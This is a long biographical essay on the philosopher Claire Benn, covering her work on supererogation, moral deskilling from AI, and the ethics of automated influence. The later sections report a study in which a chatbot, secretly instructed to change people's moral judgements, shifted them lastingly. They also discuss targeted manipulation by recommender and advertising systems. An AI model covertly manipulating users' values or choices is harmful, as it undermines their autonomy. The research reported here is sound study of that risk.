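# Claire Benn: Career and Work in Moral Philosophy and the Ethics of AI

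## Doctoral training and work on acts beyond duty, 2006 to 2019

Claire Benn is a moral philosopher at the University of Cambridge, where she works on the ethics of AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Until 2019 she published mostly on normative ethics, the part of moral philosophy that studies which acts are required, permitted or forbidden, and why. She focused on supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required, such as giving a kidney to a stranger or buying a colleague a birthday present.

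Benn's CV lists three Cambridge degrees in philosophy: a BA in 2009, with a first in every year, an MPhil in 2010 and a PhD in 2014. Rae Langton and Hallvard Lillehammer supervised her doctoral thesis, *The Nature and Value of the Supererogatory*. According to her lecturer profile on MASSOLIT, a provider of online lectures, she aimed to explain what it is for an act to go beyond duty and why ethical theories, and people, need to make room for such acts. From 2014 to 2019 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Polonsky Academy, part of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute, and most of her papers on the subject date from those years.

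### The puzzle

Suppose you come across someone trapped in a burning building. You call the fire service, and then you go in and bring the person out. Most people would admire you for going in, and most would also agree that you could have stayed on the pavement without doing anything wrong. That combination is harder to defend than it looks:

1. Going in is morally better than waiting outside.
2. If one act is morally better than another, there is more moral reason to do it.
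3. People must do whatever they have most moral reason to do.
4. So you had to go in, and waiting outside would have been wrong.

Philosophers call the link between the best act and the required act the "good-ought tie-up". Anyone who believes in supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty, has to deny that this link always holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the idea is old in Roman Catholic thought, but secular philosophers took it up only in 1958, with an article by J. O. Urmson.

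A common view is that heroism is not a duty because it requires too much sacrifice. John Rawls held that people normally have a duty to do good, but that heavy loss or risk releases them from it. Benn gives loss and risk a different role in her account.

### Comparative cost

Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, starts by asking what "optional" means, since everyone in the debate uses the word but few define it. The obvious definition, that an act is optional if it belongs to some type of act that is neither required nor forbidden, would make nearly every duty anyone performs optional. For example, if you promise to visit a friend in hospital and go on a Tuesday, your visit belongs to the type "visiting on a Tuesday", which is neither required nor forbidden, so the definition counts the promised visit as optional.

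A stricter definition, under which an optional act may belong only to such types, is instead too narrow. Someone who promises £100 and gives £200 has done what they had to do, which was to keep the promise, but has also plainly gone beyond it. David Heyd, who wrote a standard book on the subject, calls this "oversubscription". Benn had already relied on such cases in *What is Wrong with Promising to Supererogate* (2014). There she agreed with Jason Kawall that nobody can keep a promise to do something supererogatory, but rejected his reasoning because it assumed that a supererogatory act can never also fulfil an obligation.

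Benn's own definition starts from the bare minimum, which is the permissible act, or tied acts, available to a person that would cost that person least. An act is optional, in the sense that matters for supererogation, if it is permissible and costs the person more than the bare minimum, or risks doing so. To be supererogatory, it must also be good, by which Benn means better than some permissible alternative.

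The cost of an act is always relative to what the person could have done instead, not to what she had before. Someone who finds £20 with no obvious owner, and may permissibly keep it, bears a cost of £10 if she gives half to charity, even though she ends up £10 richer. Small kindnesses can therefore count as acts beyond duty, as heroic ones do. Risk also counts as a cost, because a rescuer who returns unhurt is still a hero.

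Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons deny that supererogation requires any cost to the agent. In their example, Olivia has a spare baseball ticket and gives it to Mary, a recently widowed fan. Benn revises the case to remove any remaining cost. Olivia finds a ticket to a game she cannot attend, with a bin on her right and Mary on her left. Giving Mary the ticket is good and may show Olivia's good character, but Benn denies that it goes beyond duty, because giving it away and binning it are both the bare minimum. Many readers will resist this conclusion, but Benn softens it by suggesting that binning the ticket would be bad though permissible, which philosophers call suberogatory.

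A harder objection concerns people who enjoy doing good. If you would be happier serving in a soup kitchen than lying at home, serving seems to cost you nothing, and the kinder you are, the fewer chances you have to go beyond duty. Benn answers by excluding moral satisfaction and asking what the act would cost a minimally decent person with your other tastes. This gives the right verdict, but it revises the notion of cost and does not follow from the original definition.

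None of this undermines the reasoning about the burning building. The definition needs a list of permissible acts, and Benn says openly that the sacrifice an act requires need play no part in deciding what goes on it. Duty itself might be very demanding. Benn (2013) explains the limits of duty differently in *Supererogatory Spandrels*, a Cambridge talk that became a 2017 article. In architecture, spandrels are the triangular spaces left where arches meet a dome, which look designed but are by-products. She argues that many gaps in our duties are likewise by-products of fairly uncontroversial assumptions in other parts of moral thought, so a philosopher can accept supererogatory acts without first being persuaded that they have some special value. Muñoz attempts a more direct solution in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, on which supererogation makes sense if and only if the grounds of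 rightness are comparative and have more than one dimension.

### What happens when the best is compulsory

In *The Enemy of the Good*, Benn (2018) approaches the puzzle through human psychology. She starts with Heyd's argument, which she thinks fails, that supererogatory acts leave room for free choice in a way that duties cannot, because neglecting a duty, unlike neglecting a supererogatory act, makes blame or punishment appropriate. Benn replies that a lack of acceptable alternatives does not by itself make an act unfree. In an example she takes from Serena Olsaretti, a person living in a city surrounded by lethal desert has no acceptable alternative to staying, but she stays voluntarily if she does so for her friends and her job. Similarly, you can voluntarily drive a friend home because you promised and he has no other way of getting there, without thinking about what people would say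 if you refused.

Still, the threat of sanctions may change how people behave. On a theory that always demands the best act, every shortfall deserves blame. Benn compares a person who believes such a theory with the perfectionist of clinical psychology, who sets excessive standards, feels they must be met, and dwells on failures while discounting successes. Perfectionists do worse by their own standards because they put tasks off, abandon them halfway or avoid them altogether. The moral counterpart would be a donor who spends so long working out which charity is best that she never gives.

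Psychologists also describe a healthier pattern, in which people strive for high standards without dreading mistakes. This pattern is associated with more achievement and less anxiety and procrastination. Benn treats it as the counterpart of a morality with room for supererogatory acts, in which people aim higher than duty requires but do not treat every shortfall as wrongdoing.

The evidence for her conclusion is only indirect. Most of the studies she cites report correlations in areas such as essays and work, and none followed people who had adopted a maximising moral theory. The closest case is scrupulosity, a condition in which religious people live in fear of sins they have not committed, and which interferes even with their religious life. Benn also concedes that a sense of obligation sometimes motivates people. She discusses the villagers of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, who sheltered Jews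 during the Second World War and did not regard this as going beyond duty. She replies that they felt unable to do otherwise, which is different from believing in a general duty to do whatever is best.

Even if the psychology holds, it shows that people do better when they *believe* some good acts are optional, and that belief could still be false. Benn accepts this. A maximising theory might be true and still require its followers to believe something else; Derek Parfit called such theories "self-effacing". Her conclusion is stronger for theories such as rule utilitarianism, which derive duties from the rules it would be best for people to accept. If people do worse when they are required to do the best act, the best rules do not require it, and some acts really are supererogatory.

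### Three rescues and three motives

In *Intentions, Motives and Supererogation*, Benn (2018) considers whether it matters why someone does a good deed. She compares three people who each rescue a drowning man at some risk to themselves. Amy is moved by his plight, Beth wants her name in the newspaper, and Clara wants him alive so that she can torture him later. Clara's case goes back to an exchange between John Stuart Mill and one of his critics.

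Everyone agrees about Amy. Some philosophers say that Beth's rescue is not supererogatory, because she deserves no praise for it. Others, including Heyd and Alfred Archer, say that it is, because only intentions matter, not motives, and Beth meant to save a man and did. Benn defends neither view, but argues that the second group cannot count Beth's act as supererogatory while excluding Clara's.

Clara also intends to save the man, because she cannot torture him if he dies. If one good intention is enough, her rescue is supererogatory, and so is helping an elderly neighbour with his paperwork to steal from his bank account. If further aims also count, Clara's rescue no longer qualifies, but Beth's self-serving aim counts against her too. One could say that only truly wicked aims disqualify an act. Benn answers that the two camps would then be considering the same facts and disagreeing only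 about how bad an aim must be to disqualify an act.

Benn also tests the distinction between intention and motive directly. Suppose Clara has no plan to torture anyone and saves the man out of revenge, knowing that a painful disease awaits him. Revenge is a motive that responds to something in the past, and it need not involve any further plan. It would be strange if that change alone made her rescue supererogatory. The argument leaves open the view that Clara's rescue does go beyond duty. Most people will find this view hard to accept, and Benn calls it radical and potentially counterintuitive, but she does not claim to have refuted it.

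### Two papers with Adam Bales

In *The Rationally Supererogatory*, published in the journal *Mind*, Benn and the philosopher Adam Bales argue that some acts are better than rationality requires, just as some are better than morality requires. This raises the same puzzle as in the moral case, because the most rational act seems to be the one that rationality requires. Their response starts from conflicts between kinds of standard, such as when the act that would best serve a person's own interests is not the morally best one.

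In the second paper, *Supererogation and sequence*, Bales and Benn (2020) question the literature's habit of judging acts one at a time. Their example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who on their reading never lies, cheats or defrauds anyone and never does more than duty requires. They imagine that he knows he will have exactly ten chances to give. Giving is supererogatory each time, so he may refuse each one. Yet there is something wrong with a man who refuses all ten. These judgments conflict with a principle they call Harmony, which holds that a series of acts is objectionable only if at least one act in it is.

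The problem has relatives in the theory of rational choice. Lydia has no preference between pizza and a Chinese takeaway, and a penny off either would not sway her. She swaps a discounted Chinese meal for pizza, then the pizza for a Chinese meal at full price. Each swap was reasonable, and she has thrown away a penny. Brian Hedden's response to such cases is that her series of choices is unlucky and not irrational. Bales and Benn find the same move unconvincing for Scrooge, whose conduct looks worse than unfortunate. They also decline to give up on supererogation. That leaves three ways of taking the whole series into account:

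| View | Refusals 1 to 9 | Refusal 10 | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every act shares the fault | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Only some acts are at fault | Permissible | Wrong | Objectionable |
| The fault lies in the series alone | Permissible | Permissible | Objectionable |

The view in the first row would make every omitted kindness a small wrong, and few believers in supererogation can accept that. The second view works if Scrooge has an imperfect duty, which he must carry out at some point, though he may choose when. By the tenth chance, he has no other occasions left. Bales and Benn take this view seriously but prefer the third, on which single acts and series of acts have separate norms and Harmony is false.

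One of their reasons is the case of Kwame, who may give each of his twin daughters up to £10 a week, and gives one £1 and the other £10. Raising the first sum or lowering the second would fix the problem equally well, so singling out either payment as the wrong one seems arbitrary.

The tenth chance remains awkward for their view. If refusing the first nine times means that Scrooge ought to give on the tenth, then once he has refused nine times, it seems he ought to give, and the tenth refusal is wrong after all. They reply that imperfect duties rule out certain series of acts but never require a particular act. This is consistent, but it means that Scrooge breaks no norm for single acts by refusing at his last chance, even though giving is the only way left to avoid an objectionable life. They hold the view tentatively and say that readers who find the objection plausible should prefer the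 second view.

### A case against supererogation

Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, deny that any act goes beyond duty and hold that the best available act is always obligatory. They argue that none of the main ethical theories produces a class of acts beyond duty, that belief in such acts rests on intuitions which other evidence undercuts, and that a theory without them is simpler. On their view, an act that seems good but optional, such as a gift to a less effective charity, may do some good and still fall short of duty.

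They quote Benn's account of optionality with approval and stay neutral about sacrifice, which their argument allows. If only the best acts are permissible, one of two equally good acts may still require more sacrifice than the other and so be optional in Benn's sense, but neither is better than a permissible alternative. No act would then meet her definition of acts beyond duty, though the definition would still be sound.

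The practical argument is a stronger objection to Fritts and Miller, at least where rule utilitarianism is concerned. They imagine Mary, who lives under a rule to give 20 per cent of her income because people who give more tend to grow weary and resentful. If the rule is a practical aid to doing the most good, they say, then either Mary is prone to that weariness and giving more would be worse, or she is not and must give more. Benn's psychology suggests a person who fits neither description, because she would happily give 30 per cent if left free but would give less, or nothing, if 30 per cent were demanded. This has no force against someone who simply holds that the best act is required, whatever it would be better for people to believe. Against that view, Benn would need the spandrels argument, which tries to find limits to duty in assumptions her opponents already share.

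### Technology in Jerusalem

Benn's project at the Polonsky Academy, "Artificial Goodness: Being and Doing Good in the Digital Age", was about technology from the start, even while her papers on supererogation were coming out. According to MASSOLIT's profile, writers on the ethics of technology had mostly asked how new inventions help people do wrong. Benn asked whether virtual worlds and robots also change what it is to do good, and whether doing good in these cases differs from merely seeming to.

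From 2016 she helped run a project that interviewed people about how real virtual reality felt to them, and in 2017 she taught a course on the ethics of technology at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She gave talks on virtual reality as an "empathy machine" and began to write about doctored images, a subject she later returned to. She also wrote a chapter on "Playtest", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* about a horror game that its player cannot escape. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, she suggests that virtual reality may prove no more frightening than books, films and ordinary video games once the novelty wears off.

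Benn's CV lists a draft, "Artificial Moral Agents, Slave Ethics and Supererogation", that would have joined her work on acts beyond duty with her work on the ethics of AI. She intended it for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, and in 2018 she spoke on artificial agents and slave ethics at a summer school she had organised in Jerusalem. The draft seems never to have been published. It is not among her publications on PhilPeople, where the latest entry is a 2023 handbook chapter on what makes a supererogatory act good.

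## The Australian National University and the question of moral skill, from 2019

In 2019 Benn moved from Jerusalem to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra to join Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), an interdisciplinary project on designing morally defensible AI. She gives her title there as John Vincent Fellow. Her profiles do not include the date she left for Cambridge.

HMI was part of a university scheme for large joint research projects, and ANU promised it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years. A call for doctoral students listed ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, along with nine research fellows and three PhD students (Humanising Machine Intelligence, 2020). The team planned to study the risks of existing AI systems, work out how to build shared values into machines, and then design technologies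 and institutions that put those values into practice.

ANU announced the project as an effort to design "Australian values" into AI, which raises the question of whose values those are. Seth Lazar, the philosopher who led HMI from 2018 to 2021, answered that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny. He wanted a machine's values to have the same democratic backing. On this view the public should choose the values, but engineers still have to decide what to build while the public disagrees. HMI's researchers treated this as an open problem and asked whether an autonomous system should aim at moral truth or give weight to disagreement.

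Lazar became Benn's main collaborator in Canberra, and in 2022 they published a paper together on automated influence. He had written a book on the ethics of war, and he shares her interest in acts beyond duty, on which he published a paper with Christian Barry. He ran the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at ANU and, according to his CV on the lab's website, has been a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2025.

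Benn also worked with computer scientists. In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021) argue that a machine should both stay within the rules and show that it understands and is committed to them, by choosing only courses of action that are unambiguously permissible. For example, a delivery robot that drives straight at a pedestrian and swerves at the last second may never break a rule about collisions, but the pedestrian has no way of knowing that it will swerve.

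HMI also studied how machines affect the people who use them. Its stated goal was to design systems that help people act better, not systems that make better decisions for them. A system that makes good decisions may not help people act better, because people who leave their decisions to it may get worse at deciding.

### The moral skill project

Lazar and Benn took up this problem in a project called "Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence", with Lazar as director, Benn as co-director, and Colin Klein, Jenny Davis and Toni Erskine as chief investigators. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* page, the grant was US$233,680 and ran from July 2021 to June 2024, though Benn's CV dates it from 2020 to 2023. Humanising Machine Intelligence's proposal, *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, is a research plan, so its conclusions are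 what the team expected to show.

The proposal is about moral automation, which means handing morally significant decisions to AI systems. Courts, police forces, welfare agencies and recruiters were already doing this. The team expected it to spread into private life, where a calendar assistant might decide which of two conflicting commitments you keep, and software that suggests words for your emails might offer moral advice.

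The team worried about moral deskilling, in which people lose their skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. They drew on a 2015 article by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who gave the keynote at HMI's launch. AI was too new for anyone to have followed its users over many years, so the team proposed to test the theory by philosophical argument and its empirical claims by experiment.

### Two routes to deskilling

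One argument is that moral judgement is a kind of practical wisdom, which people develop only through practical experience. If machines make the decisions, people get less of the experience they need to judge well.

One objection to this argument is that acting well and judging well are different things. Acting well, such as staying patient with a difficult relative, surely takes practice, but perhaps people can learn to judge what is right purely by thinking about it. In that case, study could replace anything that automation takes away. The team expected to reply that good judgement requires sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, which people are unlikely to have without much relevant experience. If that is right, almost everyone should accept the argument, not only virtue ethicists, who put character and practical wisdom at the centre of morality.

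The reply is plausible, but it shows only that people need experience of moral situations, not that they have to make the decisions themselves, let alone the particular decisions that AI takes over. Most people have never sentenced a burglar or assessed a benefit claim, and their moral judgement seems no worse for it. The argument is strongest for judges and caseworkers, whose skill is in the work that AI would do, and for a future in which AI takes over everyday choices too.

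The other argument would hold even if study were enough. People tend to defer to automated systems, and AI systems often deliver verdicts without showing how they reached them. Together, these tendencies separate moral verdicts from the reasons for them. The team gave the example of an AI replacing a high court that normally supports its rulings with an analysis of the case. If the AI simply ruled one way or the other, legal scholars would try to predict the next ruling instead of thinking through the reasons behind it, and their skill in legal reasoning would decline. The team expected moral skill to decline in the same way.

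The example works because the imagined court gives no reasons that anyone could study. Chatbots readily give reasons for their advice, so the example fits them less well than a system that only issues a score or a ruling. Deferring to them could still do harm, because someone who accepts an explanation without examining it gets little practice from it.

### Why it would matter, and what to do about it

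The team argued that even if machines decide well, it matters if people get worse at deciding. Their first reason comes from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the "ironies of automation". A system that handles the easy cases leaves people with the hard ones, which arrive when the system fails. But people learn to handle hard cases by working through easy ones, so the system takes away the practice they need for when it fails. The proposal pointed out that AI systems of the time were easy to fool and coped badly with cases unlike their training data. Current models handle unfamiliar problems much better, so they fail less often, but this also gives the people on standby less practice.

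The second answer is that moral norms change, but AI systems learn from past data and reproduce past values. A system trained on hiring decisions from 1950 might have kept rejecting married women long after employers had stopped. People need moral skill to notice when those values need updating.

The team also planned to look for reasons that do not depend on results. One might argue, following Aristotle, that the existence of morally skilled people is good in itself, or, following Kant, that respecting other people partly consists in deliberating about decisions that seriously affect their lives. The Kantian reason counts against automation even if no one loses a skill, because a judge who lets a machine decide has not deliberated about the defendant, even if the judge remains perfectly capable of doing so.

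The team did not think that every case of deskilling needed a cure. In some areas it might be an acceptable price for the moral benefits of automation, and in others the risk might be a reason not to automate at all. Between these extremes they suggested the following remedies:

- Institutions could keep enough human decision-makers at work to preserve the skill across society, even if most individual decisions go to machines.
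- Governments could make it easier for new companies to enter the market, so that people have different AI systems to choose between and must use their judgement in choosing.
- Designers could have a system send a random sample of its decisions to human operators.
- Designers could also build systems that give reasons for their verdicts, which addresses the argument from the opaque court.

Random sampling is the most practical of these. A welfare agency, for example, might have its staff decide one claim in fifty from scratch. Overseers who only watch a machine grow complacent, and requiring people to approve every step defeats the purpose of using one. Most of the sampled claims would be routine, which is an advantage if people learn from routine cases. But sampling gives practice only to the agency's staff, not to the general public.

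The team also saw a hopeful possibility, which they called moral "upskilling". If robots ordered the groceries and cooked the meals, parents could be more involved with their children. AI could also help philosophers fit together their judgements about many cases and separate reliable intuitions from self-serving ones. Finally, new abilities can bring new duties. People once had to move to where the world's poorest people lived in order to help them, and now they can help from home. The team expected AI to widen the range of possible moral action in a similar way. The parenting example is the weakest, because it shows only that automation frees up time, which parents may or may not use in ways that make them more skilful.

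### The cheating experiment and the later papers

The team proposed a laboratory experiment to test the psychology. Participants would first carry out an activity in which they made the moral decisions themselves or a machine made some or all of them. They would then have a chance to cheat on a task. If those who had left the decisions to the machine cheated more often, that would be some evidence for a mechanism behind deskilling.

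The team apparently never ran the experiment. The funder's page lists no results, and the MINT Lab's news about moral skill consists of talks, papers, scholarships and a radio interview. The experiment would have tested moral skill only indirectly, because people who cheat usually know that cheating is wrong, so a rise in cheating might reflect weaker motivation rather than poorer judgement. A single laboratory session also provides little evidence about skills that fade over years.

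The grant did produce philosophical work, much of it by Nick Schuster, a postdoctoral fellow at ANU from 2021 to 2025. Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that directing your attention well is a moral skill, and that recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can undermine it. Suppose you are babysitting and spend the evening staring at your phone while the child happens to sleep soundly. Nothing goes wrong, and you do nothing that a responsible babysitter wouldn't, but you are negligent because you weren't paying attention to the child.

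They compare this skill with a bicycle mechanic's. An expert sees worn gear teeth that will make the chain skip, where a novice sees only pieces of metal. A young child may stare at someone in a wheelchair, while an adult has learned from other people's reactions to notice that person's needs without defining the person by the wheelchair. This supports the team's expected reply to the objection about study, because such things seem hard to learn from theory alone. However, the adult learned by living among other people, not by making weighty decisions, so the example is weaker evidence that automating courts or welfare offices would make people worse at moral judgement.

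Schuster and Lazar base their claims about recommender systems on existing evidence, which they say suggests that online platforms interfere with this skill. They criticise the systems as companies currently design them and consider how generative AI might instead filter content in ways that protect people's attention.

Schuster is also developing an account of moral skill for deontological ethics, which is based on duties and permissions, according to the MINT Lab's *Nick Schuster* page. If it succeeds, it would support the team's expectation that people outside virtue ethics can share the worry about deskilling. In a 2026 paper, Lazar and his colleagues draw on philosophical research about moral skill to propose tests of whether language models identify what matters in a situation and recognise when they need more information, as well as whether they reach the right verdict.

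### Benn's interviews

Benn and Lazar discussed the project with Rashna Farrukh on the *Philosopher's Zone*, a programme on Australia's Radio National. According to an undated notice from Humanising Machine Intelligence, they considered whether automating moral labour threatens people's capacity for moral judgement, as automation has harmed other human skills.

In an episode of the *Imperfect World* podcast on 21 March 2022, Benn stressed the importance of considering how humans think, feel and act, and whether machines might reason and act quite differently, according to the host's summary (Hobson, 2022, *In Conversation with Claire Benn*). She and Hobson also discussed the drawbacks and compromises of digital technology and the potential value of discomfort. Discomfort is relevant to moral skill because the decisions people most want to hand over are often uncomfortable.

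### What later research has found

People now take moral questions to chatbots, much as the proposal predicted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable and then adopted its verdicts as their own standards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgements. Their judgements shifted substantially, and the shift was larger two weeks later, though their views on punishment did not change. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed how much participants gave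 to charity compared with no advice.

These studies show that AI can influence moral judgements, at least in some settings, but this is not the same as deskilling, because someone can change their mind about one case and remain just as good at thinking about the next. A 2025 article, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, comes closer to the experiment that the ANU team proposed. It attributes the increase to people being able to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest when they act through a machine. However, it concerns cheating with the machine's help, whereas the ANU team wanted to know how people behave afterwards, on their own. Direct evidence remains scarce, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the literature on moral deskilling as still mainly conceptual and narrative.

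### Normative theory and AI

Benn and Lazar also edited a collection for the journal *Philosophical Studies* with Todd Karhu of King's College London and Pamela Robinson of ANU. Eight papers were available when Lazar announced the collection on 11 March 2024 in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* (Lazar 2024). The collection's page, *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ten, including Linda Eggert's "Autonomised harming".

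The editors argue that designing acceptable AI takes more than applying the best existing moral theory. AI systems have different abilities and limits from people, so they raise questions that philosophers might never have asked otherwise, and the answers may require changes to the theory. Benn describes her approach to AI ethics similarly, as using puzzles from new technology to make progress in moral philosophy and then using that progress to make concrete suggestions about design. HMI gave an example of such a puzzle in its call for doctoral students. AI researchers have a theory of how to make decisions in sequence, but moral philosophers had no equivalent. Benn's paper with Bales on Scrooge's ten refusals, published the same year, deals with one part of that problem.

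## The critique of automated influence, 2021 to 2022

Benn and Lazar's main joint paper, *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), examines the systems that choose which advertisements, posts, videos and search results people see online. Their moral skill project was about people who hand their decisions to machines, whereas these systems influence people who have not done so. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* accepted the paper in June 2021 and published it in its 2022 volume, in a special issue that Lazar co-edited.

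Benn and Lazar define Automated Influence as the use of AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target interventions that shape their behaviour. For example, if you look at running shoes in an online shop and decide against them, software may record your visit, compare you with other shoppers and identify you as someone who might still buy. For the next week, adverts for the shoes appear beside the news you read.

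Advertising is the most obvious case of automated influence, but music services that suggest songs and social networks that order your feed are also cases. The influence may serve your ends, the company's, or both. Some of it may even be necessary, because nobody could find their way around the internet without help.

### Two kinds of criticism

Interactional objections to a practice concern what it does to particular people in particular dealings. They rest on what Benn and Lazar call self-authenticating claims. A claim is a fact about a person that can give other people duties, and it is self-authenticating if it is enough on its own to do so. Their example is the campaign against slavery. Abolitionists had practical reasons to win public support, but enslaved people's claims did not depend on anyone's agreement.

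A structural objection criticises a practice for how it distributes power, knowledge and resources, or for small effects that add up across a society. No individual has a claim to a particular distribution, so people have to decide together which one they want. A comparable case is a campaign for national self-determination, where winning people over is part of what makes the cause worthwhile.

Benn and Lazar argue that the public debate relies too heavily on interactional objections, and that the structural ones are stronger. Their definition of a structural objection favors this thesis, because it includes cases where a practice produces a social structure that then violates someone's individual claims. A critic could say that the moral force of the objection in those cases still comes from the individual claims.

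### Privacy

A company has data on a large group of people, including their taste in music (P), the podcasts they follow (Q), their browsing habits (R) and their sexuality (S). It trains a model on this data and finds that people with P, Q and R are more likely to have S. You have revealed P, Q and R, which are harmless on their own, but never S. The company can now infer that you probably have S and target you accordingly.

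The usual complaint is that the data belongs to you. Benn and Lazar doubt this, because you and the service produced the record together, and it is about the service as well as about you. Someone might reply that P, Q and R deserve special protection because they lead to S. The paper considers four versions of that reply:

| You alone should control a fact if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| the company needs it to infer S | Many other combinations of facts reveal S too, so the company rarely needs any particular one |
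| it belongs to a set of facts that is enough to infer S | The set includes the training data, which is about other people, and you cannot have sole control of that |
| it is about you and belongs to such a set | Nearly every fact about you belongs to one, and many, such as who your spouse is, are also about someone else |
| it is about you alone and belongs to such a set | This protects too little, because records of what you do on a service are also about the service |

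They consider the last version the best and say it deserves more work.

They also deny that the inference itself wrongs you. If a colleague works out from what you have told her that you are pregnant, she has not wronged you, though she might by telling the office. One could object that nobody can stop people thinking, whereas a company can switch off a model. Benn and Lazar answer that if such inferences were wrong in themselves, they would be at least slightly wrong when people made them, and they are not. This answer is rather hasty, since a colleague cannot make the same guess about fifty million people. But an objection about scale is structural, so it would support their larger argument. Other philosophers are less willing to give up the individual right. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, describe proposals to widen the right to privacy because what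 one person shares can reveal facts about another.

Even if you did have a right to control P, Q and R, you could waive it, so a great deal depends on consent. The paper gives you three options:

- A: use the service and share data that the company can use to train its models, perhaps for a small reward.
- B: use the service but share only what you cannot avoid sharing, such as your browser details and IP address.
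- C: stay off the service.

A company can train a reliable model on a sample of its users, perhaps as few as one in five. If 200 of a service's 1,000 users choose A, the company can train its model on them and apply it to everyone else. If you choose B, you miss out on the reward, and the company can still infer almost as much about you as if you had chosen A. C is not a reasonable option for people who depend on the internet for their work and friendships. Benn and Lazar assume that consent does not change what others may do to you if you had no reasonable alternative. They conclude that clicking "accept" does not make the profiling permissible.

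The example only works if the minimum reveals a lot. A model that infers S from music and podcasts cannot infer it for someone who has shared only browser details, so B keeps some of its value when the minimum reveals little. The assumption about consent also fits awkwardly with Benn's earlier work. A user who would gladly share her data anyway closely resembles the willing resident of the desert city in *The Enemy of the Good*, who stays voluntarily despite having no acceptable alternative. Benn could say that valid consent requires more than acting voluntarily, but the paper does not argue for this.

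Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that privacy law based on individual control of data is inadequate for machine learning, partly because nobody can predict which seemingly harmless facts will prove revealing. But the failure of consent does not show that a structural approach is right. Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar, in *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, their introduction to the special issue, describe an alternative from Alex Voorhoeve and Wolmarans. It does not rely on consent but still judges the sharing of data with social media companies by how it treats each person, holding that the practice is permissible if individuals had valuable enough opportunities to make choices and avoid harm.

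The structural objection to Automated Influence starts from the fact that behavioural data makes money, which gives companies a reason to record more and more of life. People help them by filling their homes with smart speakers and doorbell cameras. Benn and Lazar argue that everyone has a claim to some space where nobody can observe them. They compare violating this claim to cutting off some of a sleeping person's hair, which would be wrong even if it helped others and the sleeper never found out, because it is the sleeper's body. Similarly, people lose control over their lives if someone could watch everything they do by combining the recordings, even if nobody does.

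They also argue that constant surveillance makes a society less free and less equal. Doorbell cameras have sent data to police forces, and people would have been outraged if the state had tried to install the cameras itself. Uber's founder used to entertain people with "God View", a display of every Uber customer's location. The arguments from freedom and equality are fully structural, but the argument about the sleeper's hair is structural only on the paper's wide definition, because its conclusion is an individual claim.

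### Exploitation

Benn and Lazar define exploitation as deliberately using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other party would never accept on a more equal footing. The advantage has to affect the bargain. Google is far more powerful than an engineer it hires, but that alone does not mean it exploits her if she has other good offers.

Benn and Lazar argue that one person's data is worth almost nothing, so they reject the comparison of internet users to the owner of a masterpiece who sells it cheaply to a collector because she doesn't know its worth. They instead compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw. Most pieces have many duplicates, and the collector must spend heavily to put the puzzle together. Free search and email may be a fair price for one person's data, and free services also help people who could not afford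 to pay.

The bargain looks worse when you consider users as a group. Together they supply something enormously valuable, and they mainly get access to the services in return. The companies get the money, the knowledge that the data contains, and the power to decide what to do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments could use the companies' data about people's movements and contacts only on the companies' terms, so executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health. Benn and Lazar, adapting a phrase from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, say that a few companies control the "means of prediction". They add that the companies encourage people to think of themselves as individual customers with individual privacy settings, which makes it harder for users to bargain together.

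The idea of an agreement is the least convincing part of this argument. Under the paper's definition, exploitation requires someone to accept bad terms, and internet users have never accepted anything as a group. Benn and Lazar say users have in effect done so through many uncoordinated choices. Without that step, Benn and Lazar still have a complaint about unfair shares of power, but it may not be one about exploitation. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, defends the charge more directly and finds it justified for many platform practices, though the cases include gig work and algorithmic pricing as well as advertising.

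### Manipulation

Benn and Lazar say that you manipulate someone if you change their behaviour by undermining their power to make decisions, for instance by preying on their emotions or biases. Unlike many writers, they don't think manipulation must be hidden, because people often fall for a trick even when they know about it. They think manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines a person's autonomy and partly because it treats them as an inferior.

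Some online advertising fits this description, especially when a company works out which style of persuasion you are vulnerable to and words its message to match. Most of it just shows people products they are likely to want, as advertisers have always done. Manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to succeed and the worse it makes your choice. The studies the paper cites suggest that targeted adverts rarely change what any one person does, and the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary purchase. But Benn and Lazar say that people have suffered serious manipulation if what an algorithm kept showing them has changed their whole view of the world.

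Small effects can still matter across a population. If a campaign targets a million voters and changes the minds of one in two hundred, it has moved 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, meaning influence that will probably fail with any given person but reliably changes what the group does. Their main worry is that it gives a few people power over everyone else. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, Thomas Christiano adds in the same issue that some citizens are more vulnerable to manipulation than others, so manipulation also threatens political equality.

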